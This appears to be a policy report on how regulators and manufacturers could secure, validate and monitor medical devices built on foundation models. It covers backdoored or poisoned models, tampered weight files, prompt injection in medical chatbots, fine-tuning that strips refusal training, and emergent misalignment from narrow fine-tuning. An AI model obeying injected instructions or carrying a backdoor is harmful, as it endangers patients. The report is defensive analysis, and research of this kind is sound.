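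The formula also overstates how well random testing detects deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs by accident. Then p is practically zero for the tester, and more random tests will not help. Hu and colleagues' trigger is ordinary text, but such text may be common on one organisation's computers and absent everywhere else, so a tester at another organisation would never encounter it.

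### Tampered and malicious files

Someone who can change a model's weights file after training can corrupt the model without poisoning its training data. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that attackers can edit an open model to contain false medical information without changing its benchmark scores. They could then post the altered copy on a public site such as Hugging Face. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* concludes that such sites still lack strong records of where models come from, strong signing of files and automated checks for backdoors. It also warns about adapters, small add-on files that adjust a model for a particular task. Developers share and combine them, so one bad adapter can end up in many products.

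Opening a model file can also compromise the computer, because some common formats for saving neural networks can include code that runs as soon as the software loads the file, before anyone has tested the model. Manufacturers can protect their computers by accepting only formats that store nothing but numbers, or by first opening the file on an isolated machine.

The X-ray company can record a hash of the university's weights, but this lets it check only that the file hasn't changed since the download. If an attacker had already replaced the file on the website, the company would have recorded the hash of the replacement. Comparing it with a hash published on the same page might not help, since the attacker could have changed that too.

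A digital signature lets the manufacturer detect a model file that an attacker has substituted on the supplier's website. The supplier signs the file with a secret key, and the manufacturer checks the signature with a matching public key obtained separately. An attacker who controls the website can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. Signing takes the supplier very little effort at release, but it is difficult to arrange later if the supplier was a university group that has since broken up. The signature proves only who released the file, so a model can have a valid signature even if its training data was poisoned without the supplier's knowledge or the supplier is malicious.

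US law already requires a software component list for many connected devices. An AI version would add the weights file and its hash, the earlier model it came from, any adapters, and the training datasets. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for software component lists, already have fields for models and datasets. If a researcher discovered that a public X-ray collection contained poisoned images, each manufacturer could look up whether its model depended on that collection. The model's supplier has to provide the dataset entries, because the manufacturer usually can't work them out from the weights.

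### Leaks of training data

Neural networks sometimes memorise parts of their training data. A language model may repeat a passage from a medical record, and an attacker may be able to tell from an image model's responses whether it was trained on a particular patient's scan.

The X-ray company creates part of this risk itself by fine-tuning the network on its partner hospitals' images and then installing the weights at other hospitals. It can remove names from those images, restrict access to the file and try such attacks on its own model before release. It can't take these steps for the university's images, and if the network leaked something from pre-training, the company would have no original data to compare it with and might not recognise it as real.

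Goh and colleagues point out that an attacker can partly reconstruct some models just by querying them, so keeping the weights on a server doesn't remove the risk. For the discharge assistant, the more immediate worry is that the app sends the patient's discharge letter to the supplier with every question. The manufacturer needs a contract that specifies whether the supplier may store the letters or train on them. The manufacturer should also keep each patient's conversation separate from other patients' conversations.

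### Manipulated inputs in use

A clean model from an honest supplier can still fail when someone tampers with its inputs. In prompt injection, an attacker adds instructions to the text a language model reads, and the model follows them as though they came from the developer. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated such attacks on commercial models in 216 patient dialogues. The attacks succeeded in 94.4% of trials and in 91.7% of the most dangerous scenarios, which included recommending drugs such as thalidomide in pregnancy.

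The discharge assistant could receive such instructions through the discharge letter, especially if hospital staff had pasted in text from outside documents. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes injected instructions as often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for systems that retrieve documents or act as agents. That seems true of the assistant too, because an attacker would have to reach the supplier's training data months in advance to poison its model, while a single altered letter can be enough to inject an instruction.

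Attackers can manipulate images as well. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), researchers altered X-rays so that a classifier changed its diagnosis, though clinicians often still saw the same medical content. None of the defences they tried restored the classifier's normal performance. An attacker may not need the manufacturer's own model. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), image changes tuned on one model lowered accuracy across seven.

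An attacker could therefore develop malicious inputs on the university's public network and use them against the X-ray tool, though anyone with enough access to the hospital's systems to do so could cause harm in simpler ways. China's model standard encourages suppliers to declare their models' resistance to such inputs but does not require it.

### Which defences each party can use

Only someone with the training data can screen it for poisoned examples. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested two established methods that look for training examples a network processes unusually. On chest X-rays, a combination of the two almost perfectly ranked poisoned images as more suspicious than clean ones. On everyday photographs, 10% of them poisoned, one method flagged nothing and the other did little better than chance, even though the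 backdoor worked 97% of the time. The X-rays were only 28 pixels wide, so the good result may not hold for full-size images.

The X-ray company could run these methods on its own fine-tuning images, but it has to rely on the university for the pre-training images. Goh and colleagues want suppliers to document the sources of their data and how they filtered it, much as drug companies have to disclose where their ingredients come from. An investigator could use such records to decide where to look, though they don't prove that the data is clean.

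Manufacturers can try to repair a suspect model without finding the trigger. Khan and colleagues did this by training a new prompt on a small set of clean images and pushing it away from the suspect prompt. For MedCLIP on one set of X-rays, the method cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.6% to 5.1%. For another model on the same images, the backdoor still worked 54% of the time.

*Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that backdoor attacks had success rates near zero after the most sensitive parts of a fine-tuned model were reset to their original values. This would be useful to a manufacturer that buys a fine-tuned version of a trusted model. It wouldn't help the X-ray company, because the university's network is itself the original and has no earlier clean version to restore.

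Input filters are easier to add but less effective. Khan and colleagues tried four, including blurring and compressing the images. On the X-rays where the new prompt had cut the success rate of MedCLIP's backdoor to 5.1%, the best filter cut it only to 52%. On another set of X-rays, one filter lowered accuracy on normal images from 61% to 34%, which is too low for a medical device. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a related defence, in which the device adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the results. They proved that this blocks small manipulations under certain conditions, but an attacker who knows how much noise the device adds can get past it with a larger change.

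For language models, a manufacturer can also check the output. Alber and colleagues built a screen that compares a model's medical statements with a database of known medical relationships. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, it caught 91.9% of harmful responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful. About 8 in 100 harmful responses would still reach patients, but the maker of the discharge assistant could use such a screen without the supplier's help.

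Isolation limits what an attack can achieve. The X-ray software can run without internet access and with permission only to read images and reorder the list, so malicious code in the model file could do little else. Goh and colleagues recommend giving language models no more access than they need. In their example, an assistant for hospital staff can draft discharge instructions and prepare medication changes, but a clinician has to approve the changes before the assistant updates the record.

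Goh and colleagues also want hospital IT security teams to verify a model's origin and its backdoor tests before deployment. A large hospital might manage this, but a small rural one probably couldn't, and it would know even less about the university's network than the X-ray company does.

### Security under each policy option

A model standard would be most useful against risks that arise before the manufacturer receives the model, while manufacturer controls are more effective against risks that arise in use.

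| Risk | What a model standard could require of the supplier | What the manufacturer could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Screen the data and record their sources | Test the topics and patients that matter for the intended use, and screen outputs |
| Backdoor in the weights | Control who can change the data and weights, and allow outside testing | Try to repair the model, and limit the harm a wrong output can do |
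| Tampered or malicious file | Sign the file and issue a component list | Check any signature, accept only safe formats and open files in isolation |
| Leak of training data | Remove identifying details and test for memorised records | Do the same for its own fine-tuning data, and set contract terms for data it sends out |
| Manipulated inputs | Test the model's resistance and report the results | Filter inputs, restrict access and require approval for risky actions |

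The case for a standard is clearest for file tampering. Signing a model file takes little effort and works well, but the manufacturer can't do it for the supplier. The standard could require a signature and a component list, which any manufacturer could check in minutes.

A certificate would give much less assurance about backdoors than it seemed to. A certifier that reviewed only documents would learn no more than the supplier knew and was willing to disclose. A supplier whose data someone else had poisoned wouldn't know about the backdoor, and a malicious supplier wouldn't disclose it. Testing the model on thousands of ordinary cases would add little. The certificate could truthfully state that the supplier kept good records and that the tests found no backdoor, but not that the model had none.

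The X-ray company would therefore need the same safeguards whether or not its network was certified. Letting the software move images only up the list would limit the harm from a backdoor, as it does for an ordinary miss. The discharge assistant has no such protection while its language model writes the advice, which gives its maker another reason to restrict the assistant to clinician-approved answers.

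## Validation: whether evidence about a model carries over to a device

A model that nobody has tampered with can still give wrong answers about the patients a device serves. A model standard would save manufacturers a great deal of work if one set of tests on the model could reveal these errors for all of them. But if each finished device needs its own tests, most of the burden stays with the manufacturer whatever the standard contains. In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices, FDA strongly favors testing the device. The experiments mostly support this, although manufacturers could share more of the work than they do now.

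### Why FDA would test the finished device

*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency is considering evaluating what it calls "the final user-facing device, as configured", rather than the foundation model alone "or other isolated subcomponent". Under this approach, a manufacturer would have to test the language model and its safety filter working together and could not rely on separate tests of each.

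According to the law firm WSGR, a foundation model's benchmark scores are unlikely to be enough to validate a device, because the device's performance also depends on its instructions to the model, the documents it retrieves, its guardrails, the clinical workflow and the user interface. For example, two companies could build discharge assistants on the same language model. One tells the model to answer in two short sentences, and the other sends it the hospital's heart failure guideline with every question. If a patient asks about a missed tablet, the second app might warn them not to double the next dose and the first might not, even though the model's medical exam score is the same for both.

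FDA also doubts that the usual way of testing software will work. Manufacturers normally test a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but a patient can type almost anything into the discharge assistant. FDA's alternative is a "competency-based" approach, loosely modelled on how medicine examines and licenses clinicians without testing them on every case they will meet.

The amount of testing would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics reports that FDA's examples class advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy as low risk, but class advice on adjusting basal insulin, or on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, as high risk even though the device only provides information. The discharge assistant's advice on missed heart tablets looks more like the insulin example, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower its risk.

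Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA does not say how much evidence each level of risk requires. The assistant's maker could estimate its product's level of risk and still not know what study to run.

### Benchmarking

The first stage, benchmarking, uses well-defined, reusable tests and datasets to measure the device at one point in time, without involving patients in care. A manufacturer could also write tests for its own product. Innolitics lists ten elements, and FDA would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk. The examples in the right-hand column below are invented.

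| Group | Element | Possible test of the discharge assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | A patient first mentions waking up breathless in the fourth message. How many more messages pass before the app tells them to get help? |
| Safety | Staying within scope | A patient begs for advice about a relative's chest pain |
| Safety | Admitting uncertainty | A question on which guidelines have recently changed |
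| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Whether ibuprofen is safe with the patient's heart failure drugs |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Does the app ask about weight gain before it reassures someone about swollen ankles? |
| Clinical proficiency | Handling quantities | A patient enters their weight in pounds as kilograms |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Replies to a patient who reads poorly |
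| Generalisability | Robustness | The same question, reworded and repeated 20 times |
| Generalisability | Performance across subgroups | Questions in different dialects |
| Agentic | Planning and using tools safely | Not applicable unless the app can act, for example by ordering repeat prescriptions |

An app could pass the first test by telling everyone to go to hospital, so FDA would also count needless escalation as harm. It would count refusing reasonable questions as a failure. Testers would follow realistic conversations over several messages, because a chat that begins with general information can gradually turn into instructions.

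FDA would want manufacturers to set the methods and pass criteria in advance and use judges who are independent of both the manufacturer and the model's supplier. A judge could be another language model if it met the same independence rule. A manufacturer that used one would still need some human judges, because MHRA found that automated judging is not enough on its own.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency". It wants evaluations to name the tasks a device should perform safely, and to report where the device is and isn't reliable and what uncertainty remains. In practice this may be quite close to FDA's position, since FDA would also choose tests by intended use. But the Chamber has a point about the word, because a patient who hears that an app is "competent" in heart failure may trust it with questions that nobody tested.

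A more serious problem with public benchmarks is that a model may have memorised the answers if its training data contained the test questions. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) cites work by Xia and colleagues, who altered the problems in HumanEval, a common programming benchmark. The scores of 51 models fell by an average of 39.4%. Some of the new problems were harder, so memorisation can't explain the whole drop, and the result may not apply to medical benchmarks. But a manufacturer that knows only the published score can't tell how much of it came from memorisation.

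### Clinical confirmation

In the second stage, clinical confirmation, the manufacturer checks the device under conditions closer to real use. FDA describes five approaches, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure. The maker of the discharge assistant could use them as follows:

1. Retrospective evaluation: run the app on questions that patients asked the ward's telephone line last year.
2. Shadow deployment: let the app draft replies to live questions and record them, while nurses answer the patients as usual.
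3. Standardised patients: have trained actors use the app.
4. Clinician adjudication: ask clinicians to judge the app's replies in real cases.
5. A prospective study: give the app to patients and follow what happens to them, perhaps with a randomised control group.

FDA says not every device would need the last of these. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency has asked how manufacturers should choose and justify an approach. The Chamber wants examples of when shadow deployment would provide enough evidence.

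Whichever approach the manufacturer takes, it needs something to compare the device with. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two of FDA's suggestions, a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". Where a clinician uses the device, FDA might assess the clinician and device together. According to WSGR, FDA has also asked whether the device should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would get without it.

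The choice of comparator could decide whether the discharge assistant passes. A mediocre app might be better than no advice, which may be the only alternative at eleven at night, but could do badly against a panel of heart failure nurses.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. That seems mostly right, so FDA could ask for much of this testing under existing rules. Lenz also points out that a manufacturer should derive its pass criteria from its design requirements, but that FDA does not discuss how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary. The X-ray company has a similar difficulty when it tries to specify what the university's network should do.

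### Bias before and after fine-tuning

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether reducing the bias in a supplier's model would make the devices built on it fairer. Before fine-tuning, they altered RoBERTa, the language model behind the cognitive test TELL 2.0, to change how strongly it reflected social stereotypes. They then fine-tuned the altered versions for two tasks, predicting people's occupations from short biographies and spotting toxic comments.

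Reducing bias in the pre-trained model before fine-tuning did little to make the final classifiers fairer. Differences between groups in the fine-tuning data explained the classifiers' unequal treatment better than the pre-trained model's stereotypes did. But pre-training still had some influence, because simple ways of rebalancing the fine-tuning data didn't work well on a pre-trained model.

These were two non-medical tasks and one language model, which is now old. A study of medical images soon gave less reassuring results about what a device can inherit. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on the outputs of an unmodified Google chest X-ray model, using scans from 42,884 patients. For Black patients, performance at detecting fluid around the lungs was 10.7% to 11.6% below the average across all groups.

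The two results are consistent if a device inherits more bias when its manufacturer retrains less of the model, but neither study tested this directly. If it is true, the X-ray company should worry more about the university's data when it retrains only the last few layers than when it retrains the whole network.

A model used as supplied can also be biased. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with radiologists on chest X-rays. The models missed disease more often in marginalised groups, and some of their worst results were for Black women. A supplier could run that test once and publish the result, which a manufacturer would be wise to read before choosing a model. But Steed and colleagues' work suggests that the manufacturer would still need to measure bias in its own product, even if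 the supplier's result was good.

### Safeguards after fine-tuning

Suppliers train language models to refuse harmful requests and test how well the models do so, but fine-tuning can undo this training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023).

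Their result on harmless data matters more for a manufacturer acting in good faith. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, and sent it 330 harmful requests. The share of harmful replies rose from about 5% to about 30%, and for Meta's Llama 2 from under 1% to about 16%.

Later researchers found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can change its behaviour far outside that subject. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, among other harmful datasets. Some of the models gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. The researchers used bad advice on purpose, but a manufacturer that fine-tuned on old patient messages could include some without noticing.

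Fine-tuning can also improve safety. In *MedSafetyBench*, Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that publicly available medical language models did poorly on their test of harmful medical requests, but improved after fine-tuning on examples of safe replies, without losing medical ability.

The discharge assistant's maker uses the supplier's language model unchanged, so the supplier's tests of how the model responds to harmful requests are still informative. Those tests don't cover the app's own instructions or the discharge letters it sends. If the maker later fine-tuned the model on nurses' past replies to make it sound friendlier, it could no longer rely on the supplier's results at all.

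### Performance at other hospitals

A pathology model analyses images of tissue on glass slides. Hospitals stain and scan slides in slightly different ways, so a network can learn to recognise the hospital as well as the disease. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) measured this in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They compared ten public models by checking whether each treated images as similar because they showed the same kind of tissue or cancer, or because they came from the same hospital.

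Only one of the ten models captured biology more strongly than the hospital an image came from, and only slightly. The models' outputs predicted the hospital more accurately than the type of cancer. When a classifier built on one of these models chose the wrong type of cancer, the mistake could often be traced to images of that type from the same hospital.

Test results can badly mislead a manufacturer if one hospital supplies most of its cancer slides and another supplies most of its healthy ones. A classifier that has only learned to tell the hospitals apart would score very well on more slides from those two hospitals, then fail at a third. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen and colleagues (2025) extended the earlier work with 20 models and images from 34 medical centres, and found some weakness of this kind in all 20.

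A device built on a pathology foundation model can work well in new hospitals. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer biomarker detection* (Campanella and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model fine-tuned to predict from a slide whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects treatment. The study used 8,461 slides from several countries and reported an AUC of 0.847 at the hospital where the tool was developed and 0.870 elsewhere. The AUC is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen tumour with the mutation a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it.

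They then ran the tool silently on new patients, much like the shadow deployment in FDA's list, got an AUC of 0.890, and estimated that the tool could cut the number of rapid genetic tests by up to 43%. This is encouraging evidence for one tool, and it came from testing that tool at outside hospitals and on new patients. Nobody could have inferred it from the original model's benchmark scores.

For text, the closest example is the Swedish clinical language model that needed a lot more fine-tuning and labelling before it could find adverse drug reactions in records. St John Lynch and colleagues find this unsurprising, because hospitals document patients differently. Pre-training on Swedish clinical text presumably helped, but it wasn't enough for this task. The model's final F1 score of around 0.8 is also harder to interpret than it looks, as the X-ray tool can illustrate.

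### How disease prevalence changes the result

Suppose the X-ray company tests its tool on 1,000 images, half of which show a collapsed lung. The tool has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the images with a collapsed lung. Its specificity is also 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of the other images unflagged. It therefore flags 450 images with a collapsed lung and 50 without, so 90% of its flags are correct.

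In an emergency department, collapsed lungs are much less common. If 2% of the patients have one, 1,000 X-rays include 20 collapsed lungs. The tool flags 18 of these, along with 98 of the other 980 images. Only 18 of its 116 flags are right, or about 16%, even though the network, its sensitivity and its specificity are the same as before.

In general, the chance that a positive result is right is

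(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

Whether 16% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. Hospitals might accept it for a tool that only reorders a queue. If the discharge assistant had the same figures for spotting dangerous symptoms, 98 of every 1,000 patients would go to hospital unnecessarily, which is the needless escalation FDA wants to measure.

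The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting, but the pathology studies give reason to doubt this. If specificity fell to 80% at a new hospital, the tool would raise 196 false flags per 1,000 patients, and only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

The F1 score also changes with prevalence, because it depends partly on the share of flags that are correct. For the X-ray tool, it falls from 0.90 on the half-and-half images to about 0.26 in the emergency department. So the Swedish model's 0.8 applies to records where drug reactions are about as common as they were in the test. The score also doesn't show the balance between missed reactions and false alarms. A model could reach 0.8 by finding 80% of the reactions with 80% of its flags correct, or by finding 69% with 95% correct. A manufacturer that cares most about missed reactions would much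 prefer the first.

### How many patients a test needs

The X-ray company also has to decide how many collapsed lungs to test. If it expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants to know it to within 5 percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, the standard approximation gives

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 139 collapsed lungs.

At 2% prevalence, the company would need X-rays from roughly 7,000 unselected patients, on average, to find 139 cases. About half the time, 7,000 patients would include fewer than that, so a careful company might plan for 8,000. The worst-case testing, which requires 59 cases without a miss, checks only whether sensitivity is at least 95%.

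The company could instead pick 139 images with a collapsed lung and 139 without from hospital archives. This would let it estimate both sensitivity and specificity to within about 5 percentage points, with far less work. It could then use those estimates and the prevalence at each customer's hospital to calculate how often a flag would be right there.

But archives may not contain a representative sample. Large lung collapses are easier to find and label than small ones, and a healthy chest is easier to rule out than one with old scars or a skin fold that looks like the edge of a collapsed lung. A tool that scores 90% on selected images may do worse on unselected patients. A sensible plan would test the tool on selected images first, then check the result with a shadow deployment on unselected patients.

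If the company wanted the same precision separately for patients standing and lying down, on each of two types of machine, it would need 139 cases of collapsed lung in each of the four groups. Finding them would take about 28,000 unselected patients if the groups are equally common, and more if they aren't. The university's tests can't reduce that number unless they measured performance on the same task in similar patients. The university never trained its network to find collapsed lungs, so it has no sensitivity figure for that task.

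### What tests of the model can do

Tests of the model are still useful, most obviously for rejecting bad candidates before anyone spends money on them. The X-ray company could download three networks, leave them unchanged, and train a new output layer for each on the same few hundred labelled images. If one network did far worse than the others, or mainly sorted images by hospital, the company could drop it within days. Someone else could also run the comparison once and publish it. St John Lynch and colleagues argue that knowing where a model's data came from would help developers spot problems earlier.

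A poor result is more useful here than a good one. A network with good general features may still perform badly on trolley patients, but one that can barely distinguish a lung from a rib is unlikely to be worth developing. Fine-tuning can make up for mediocre initial performance, as the Swedish researchers found, so a manufacturer with plenty of labelled data might reasonably keep a candidate that a smaller company would reject.

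Model tests can also find failures that several devices share. Suppose the university's network handles X-rays of patients with pacemakers badly, and 1 in 50 patients with a collapsed lung has a pacemaker. The company's 139 cases would include about three such patients. If the tool missed two of them, the company might attribute the misses to chance, and so might every other company that used the network. An evaluator who gathered X-rays from 139 patients with both a collapsed lung and a pacemaker could measure the problem properly and warn all the companies.

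Such warnings would matter more as companies put one model into many products. If Aidoc's two CT tools share one foundation model, for example, a flaw in it could affect both sets of patients.

A common exam would also let FDA reviewers compare scores across applications, which they can't do if each company writes its own test. Innolitics likes the idea for this reason. But FDA would give the exam to the finished device, so each device would need its own score even though manufacturers can reuse the questions and scoring rules.

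| Test | What someone could do once for each model version | What each manufacturer would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between training and test data | Publish the list of training datasets | Check its own test data against the list |
| Speed and repeatability | Measure them on stated hardware | Measure the finished device on customers' hardware |
| Medical knowledge | Run a common exam to reject weak models | Repeat it with the device's own instructions, documents and filters |
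| Sensitivity to the hospital | Compare images from many hospitals | Test at hospitals that supplied no development data |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Test the model as supplied | Test it in the device, and again after any fine-tuning |
| Bias | Report results by patient group for common tasks | Measure each relevant group for the intended use |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Collect and label a shared set of cases | Run the finished device on them, then on its own patients |
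| Share of positive results that are right | Nothing useful, because it depends on the setting | Calculate it from local prevalence and check it in use |
| Effect on clinicians and patients | Nothing useful | Observe people using the device |

China's standard for pre-trained models already includes several of the tests in the middle column. A supplier that changes its model would have to repeat them, and so would a manufacturer that adopts the new version.

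Of the ways to cooperate, sharing test cases would probably save the most money, because collecting and labelling cases costs far more than running a device on them. The cases would lose their value if suppliers trained on them, so someone has to keep them secret. FDA has asked whether qualified third parties could hold such datasets, run parts of the assessment or provide expert judges. WSGR reports that the agency cites two existing FDA programmes as possible templates, one that accredits test laboratories and one that approves tools for use by many manufacturers.

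FDA's discussion paper doesn't cover the X-ray tool, but a laboratory could just as easily keep a hidden collection of chest X-rays for testing it. The company would submit its finished software and receive a score without seeing the images. The company would still have to show that its emergency patients resemble those in the collection.

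## What happens when the model changes after the device is sold

Test results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. The X-ray company can keep using that version for years, because it holds its own copy of the weights. The discharge assistant's supplier could change its language model, and patients would get different advice the same day, even though the app's manufacturer had changed nothing. The supplier could also retire the model, and the app would stop working unless the manufacturer had a replacement ready.

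FDA staff wrote in 2024 that generative devices may often rely on models "meant to change rapidly and often". Device rules are mostly written on the assumption that the manufacturer makes the changes. As Lenz points out, the US quality system rule requires new verification after a design change, but a generative device can drift without a design change. The discharge assistant's manufacturer would have no reason to open a change record for a model update it didn't know about.

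### Dated versions and aliases

Each time the app sends a question, it names the model that should answer. Some names refer to one dated version. Others, called aliases, refer to whichever version the supplier currently recommends. A developer who uses an alias automatically gets improvements and any new faults.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) checked what nine suppliers of online models disclose about versions. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five explained in their product documentation how to stay on a fixed version. Two published a full list of which version each alias currently refers to. DeepSeek, a Chinese supplier, has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind it several times. Anthropic and Google disclose that their aliases move to newer versions.

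A manufacturer that uses a dated model name still has to trust the supplier that the model hasn't changed. Abraham and Bucknall found no supplier that published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in its safety documents. Even if the weights stay the same, the supplier can change the software around them, such as the hidden instructions, the safety filters or the routing that decides which model gets a question. A manufacturer that buys access through a cloud company has to monitor that company too. Six of the seven such hosts in the study met three of four transparency criteria. The hosts mostly fell short on disclosing changes made earlier in the supply chain and on disclosing quantization, which means storing the weights less precisely to save computing power.

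### How often online models change

Abraham and Bucknall cite several earlier studies that found commercial models behaving differently over time, often without notice to users. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 online model endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes at 29 of them. The rate was about 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes, both hosting companies.

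A language model gives each possible next token a probability. The researchers send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the researchers average several requests and compare the averages from two dates. They then shuffle the results between the dates many times to see how often chance alone would produce as large a difference. In laboratory trials, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Running it every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for repeating a set of 100 algebra questions.

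The method detects any lasting difference, so the 37 changes did not necessarily make answers worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists causes as mundane as a different graphics chip, as well as routing errors that send requests to misconfigured servers. Most of the endpoints belonged to hosts that mainly run open models, so the rates may not apply to the discharge assistant's supplier. But 160 of the 189 endpoints showed no change, which suggests that a manufacturer can reasonably ask for stability.

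The discharge assistant's maker could run this check every hour and repeat its medical tests only when the check detected a change. The maker would need a supplier that reveals the probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to such models, revealed them.

### What the manufacturer can do about an update

The manufacturer should first tie the device to one version of the model, by using a dated version name wherever the supplier offers one. The drawback is that the device keeps that version's faults. If the supplier trains a newer version to resist injected instructions, the device won't benefit until the manufacturer switches to it. For a medical device this is usually acceptable, since the manufacturer can at least test the new version before patients use it.

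The manufacturer should then secure advance notice by contract. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) recommends that companies review their terms on versions, update notices, audit rights, incident response and contingency plans. The length of the notice also matters. Suppose the discharge assistant's maker needs two weeks to rerun its benchmark, six weeks for a shadow deployment and five months to prepare a submission and get it cleared. Ninety days' notice of the model's retirement would cover the testing but not the clearance.

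The contract should also permit the testing. Six of the nine suppliers that Abraham and Bucknall studied restricted benchmarking in their terms, or banned some competitive uses in ways that could discourage outside evaluation. Those clauses probably weren't written to stop a company from checking its own app, but it would be wise to get permission in writing.

When the manufacturer is told of a new model version, it reruns the benchmark it used to get the device cleared. It should test the whole finished app, since instructions tuned to the old model may work badly with the new one. It should also compare results for each group of questions separately, because a new version could answer more questions correctly overall and still get worse at recognising that a breathless patient needs help.

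The manufacturer must then decide whether the change needs a new submission. A device cleared through 510(k) needs one if the change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or if its intended use changes in a major way. Replacing the model that writes the advice could easily meet the first condition. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA is considering options for generative devices that range from a record in the manufacturer's own quality system to authorisation before the change takes effect. The agency has not said where in this range a routine model update would fall.

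If the new version performs badly, the manufacturer goes back to the old one. The X-ray company reinstalls the previous file, which it should have kept. The discharge assistant's maker can return to the old version only while the supplier still runs it. After that, it needs another model it has already tested, or a reduced service that gives only clinician-approved answers. It should build that fallback before launch, because it may have only hours to switch.

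### How a predetermined change control plan works

A predetermined change control plan lets a US manufacturer get approval for some future changes in advance. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to market the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without another submission, provided it follows the plan exactly and the device keeps its intended use. Covington notes that FDA authorised the first plans as early as 2020, before Congress wrote the idea into law.

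*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the three parts that FDA's final guidance requires. The table applies them to an invented change for each example device.

| Part of the plan | X-ray tool: the company retrains it on more images from portable machines | Discharge assistant: the supplier updates its model unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications: specific changes that someone can verify | Fewer missed collapsed lungs in patients lying down | The manufacturer doesn't know what will change |
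| Modification protocol: data, retraining, tests, pass marks, release and rollback | The company picks the images, retrains, tests on images it held back, and releases the new version only if it passes | The supplier has already retrained and released the model, and may have withdrawn the old one |
| Impact assessment: benefits and risks, for each change and for all of them together | The company weighs fewer misses against more false alarms | The manufacturer can only guess at the risks |

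The plan suits the X-ray tool well, and the guidance includes an X-ray triage product among its examples. The company could not use the plan to add a new claim, such as finding broken ribs, because that would change what the device is for.

A plan could even make matters worse for the discharge assistant. If a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, the device may count as adulterated or misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell. If the assistant's manufacturer had promised in its plan to run a full set of tests before any new model reached patients, it would break that promise as soon as the supplier swapped the model without warning.

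The plan becomes more workable once the model version is fixed. It could then cover only a move to the supplier's next dated version, and allow that move only if the finished app met every original pass mark. FDA might not find this specific enough, because the manufacturer still couldn't say how the next version would differ. Hall Render doubts that companies can fully specify changes to generative devices in advance. The plan normally has to be submitted with the original application, so a cautious manufacturer would ask FDA about it before applying.

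### Question 24 and FDA's monitoring methods

In Question 24 of its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to a supplier's foundation model that may affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Covington reports that the agency wants comments on both contracts and technical controls. This approach leaves the manufacturer responsible for finding and assessing the changes, and a supplier that gave no notice would still not be breaking any device rule.

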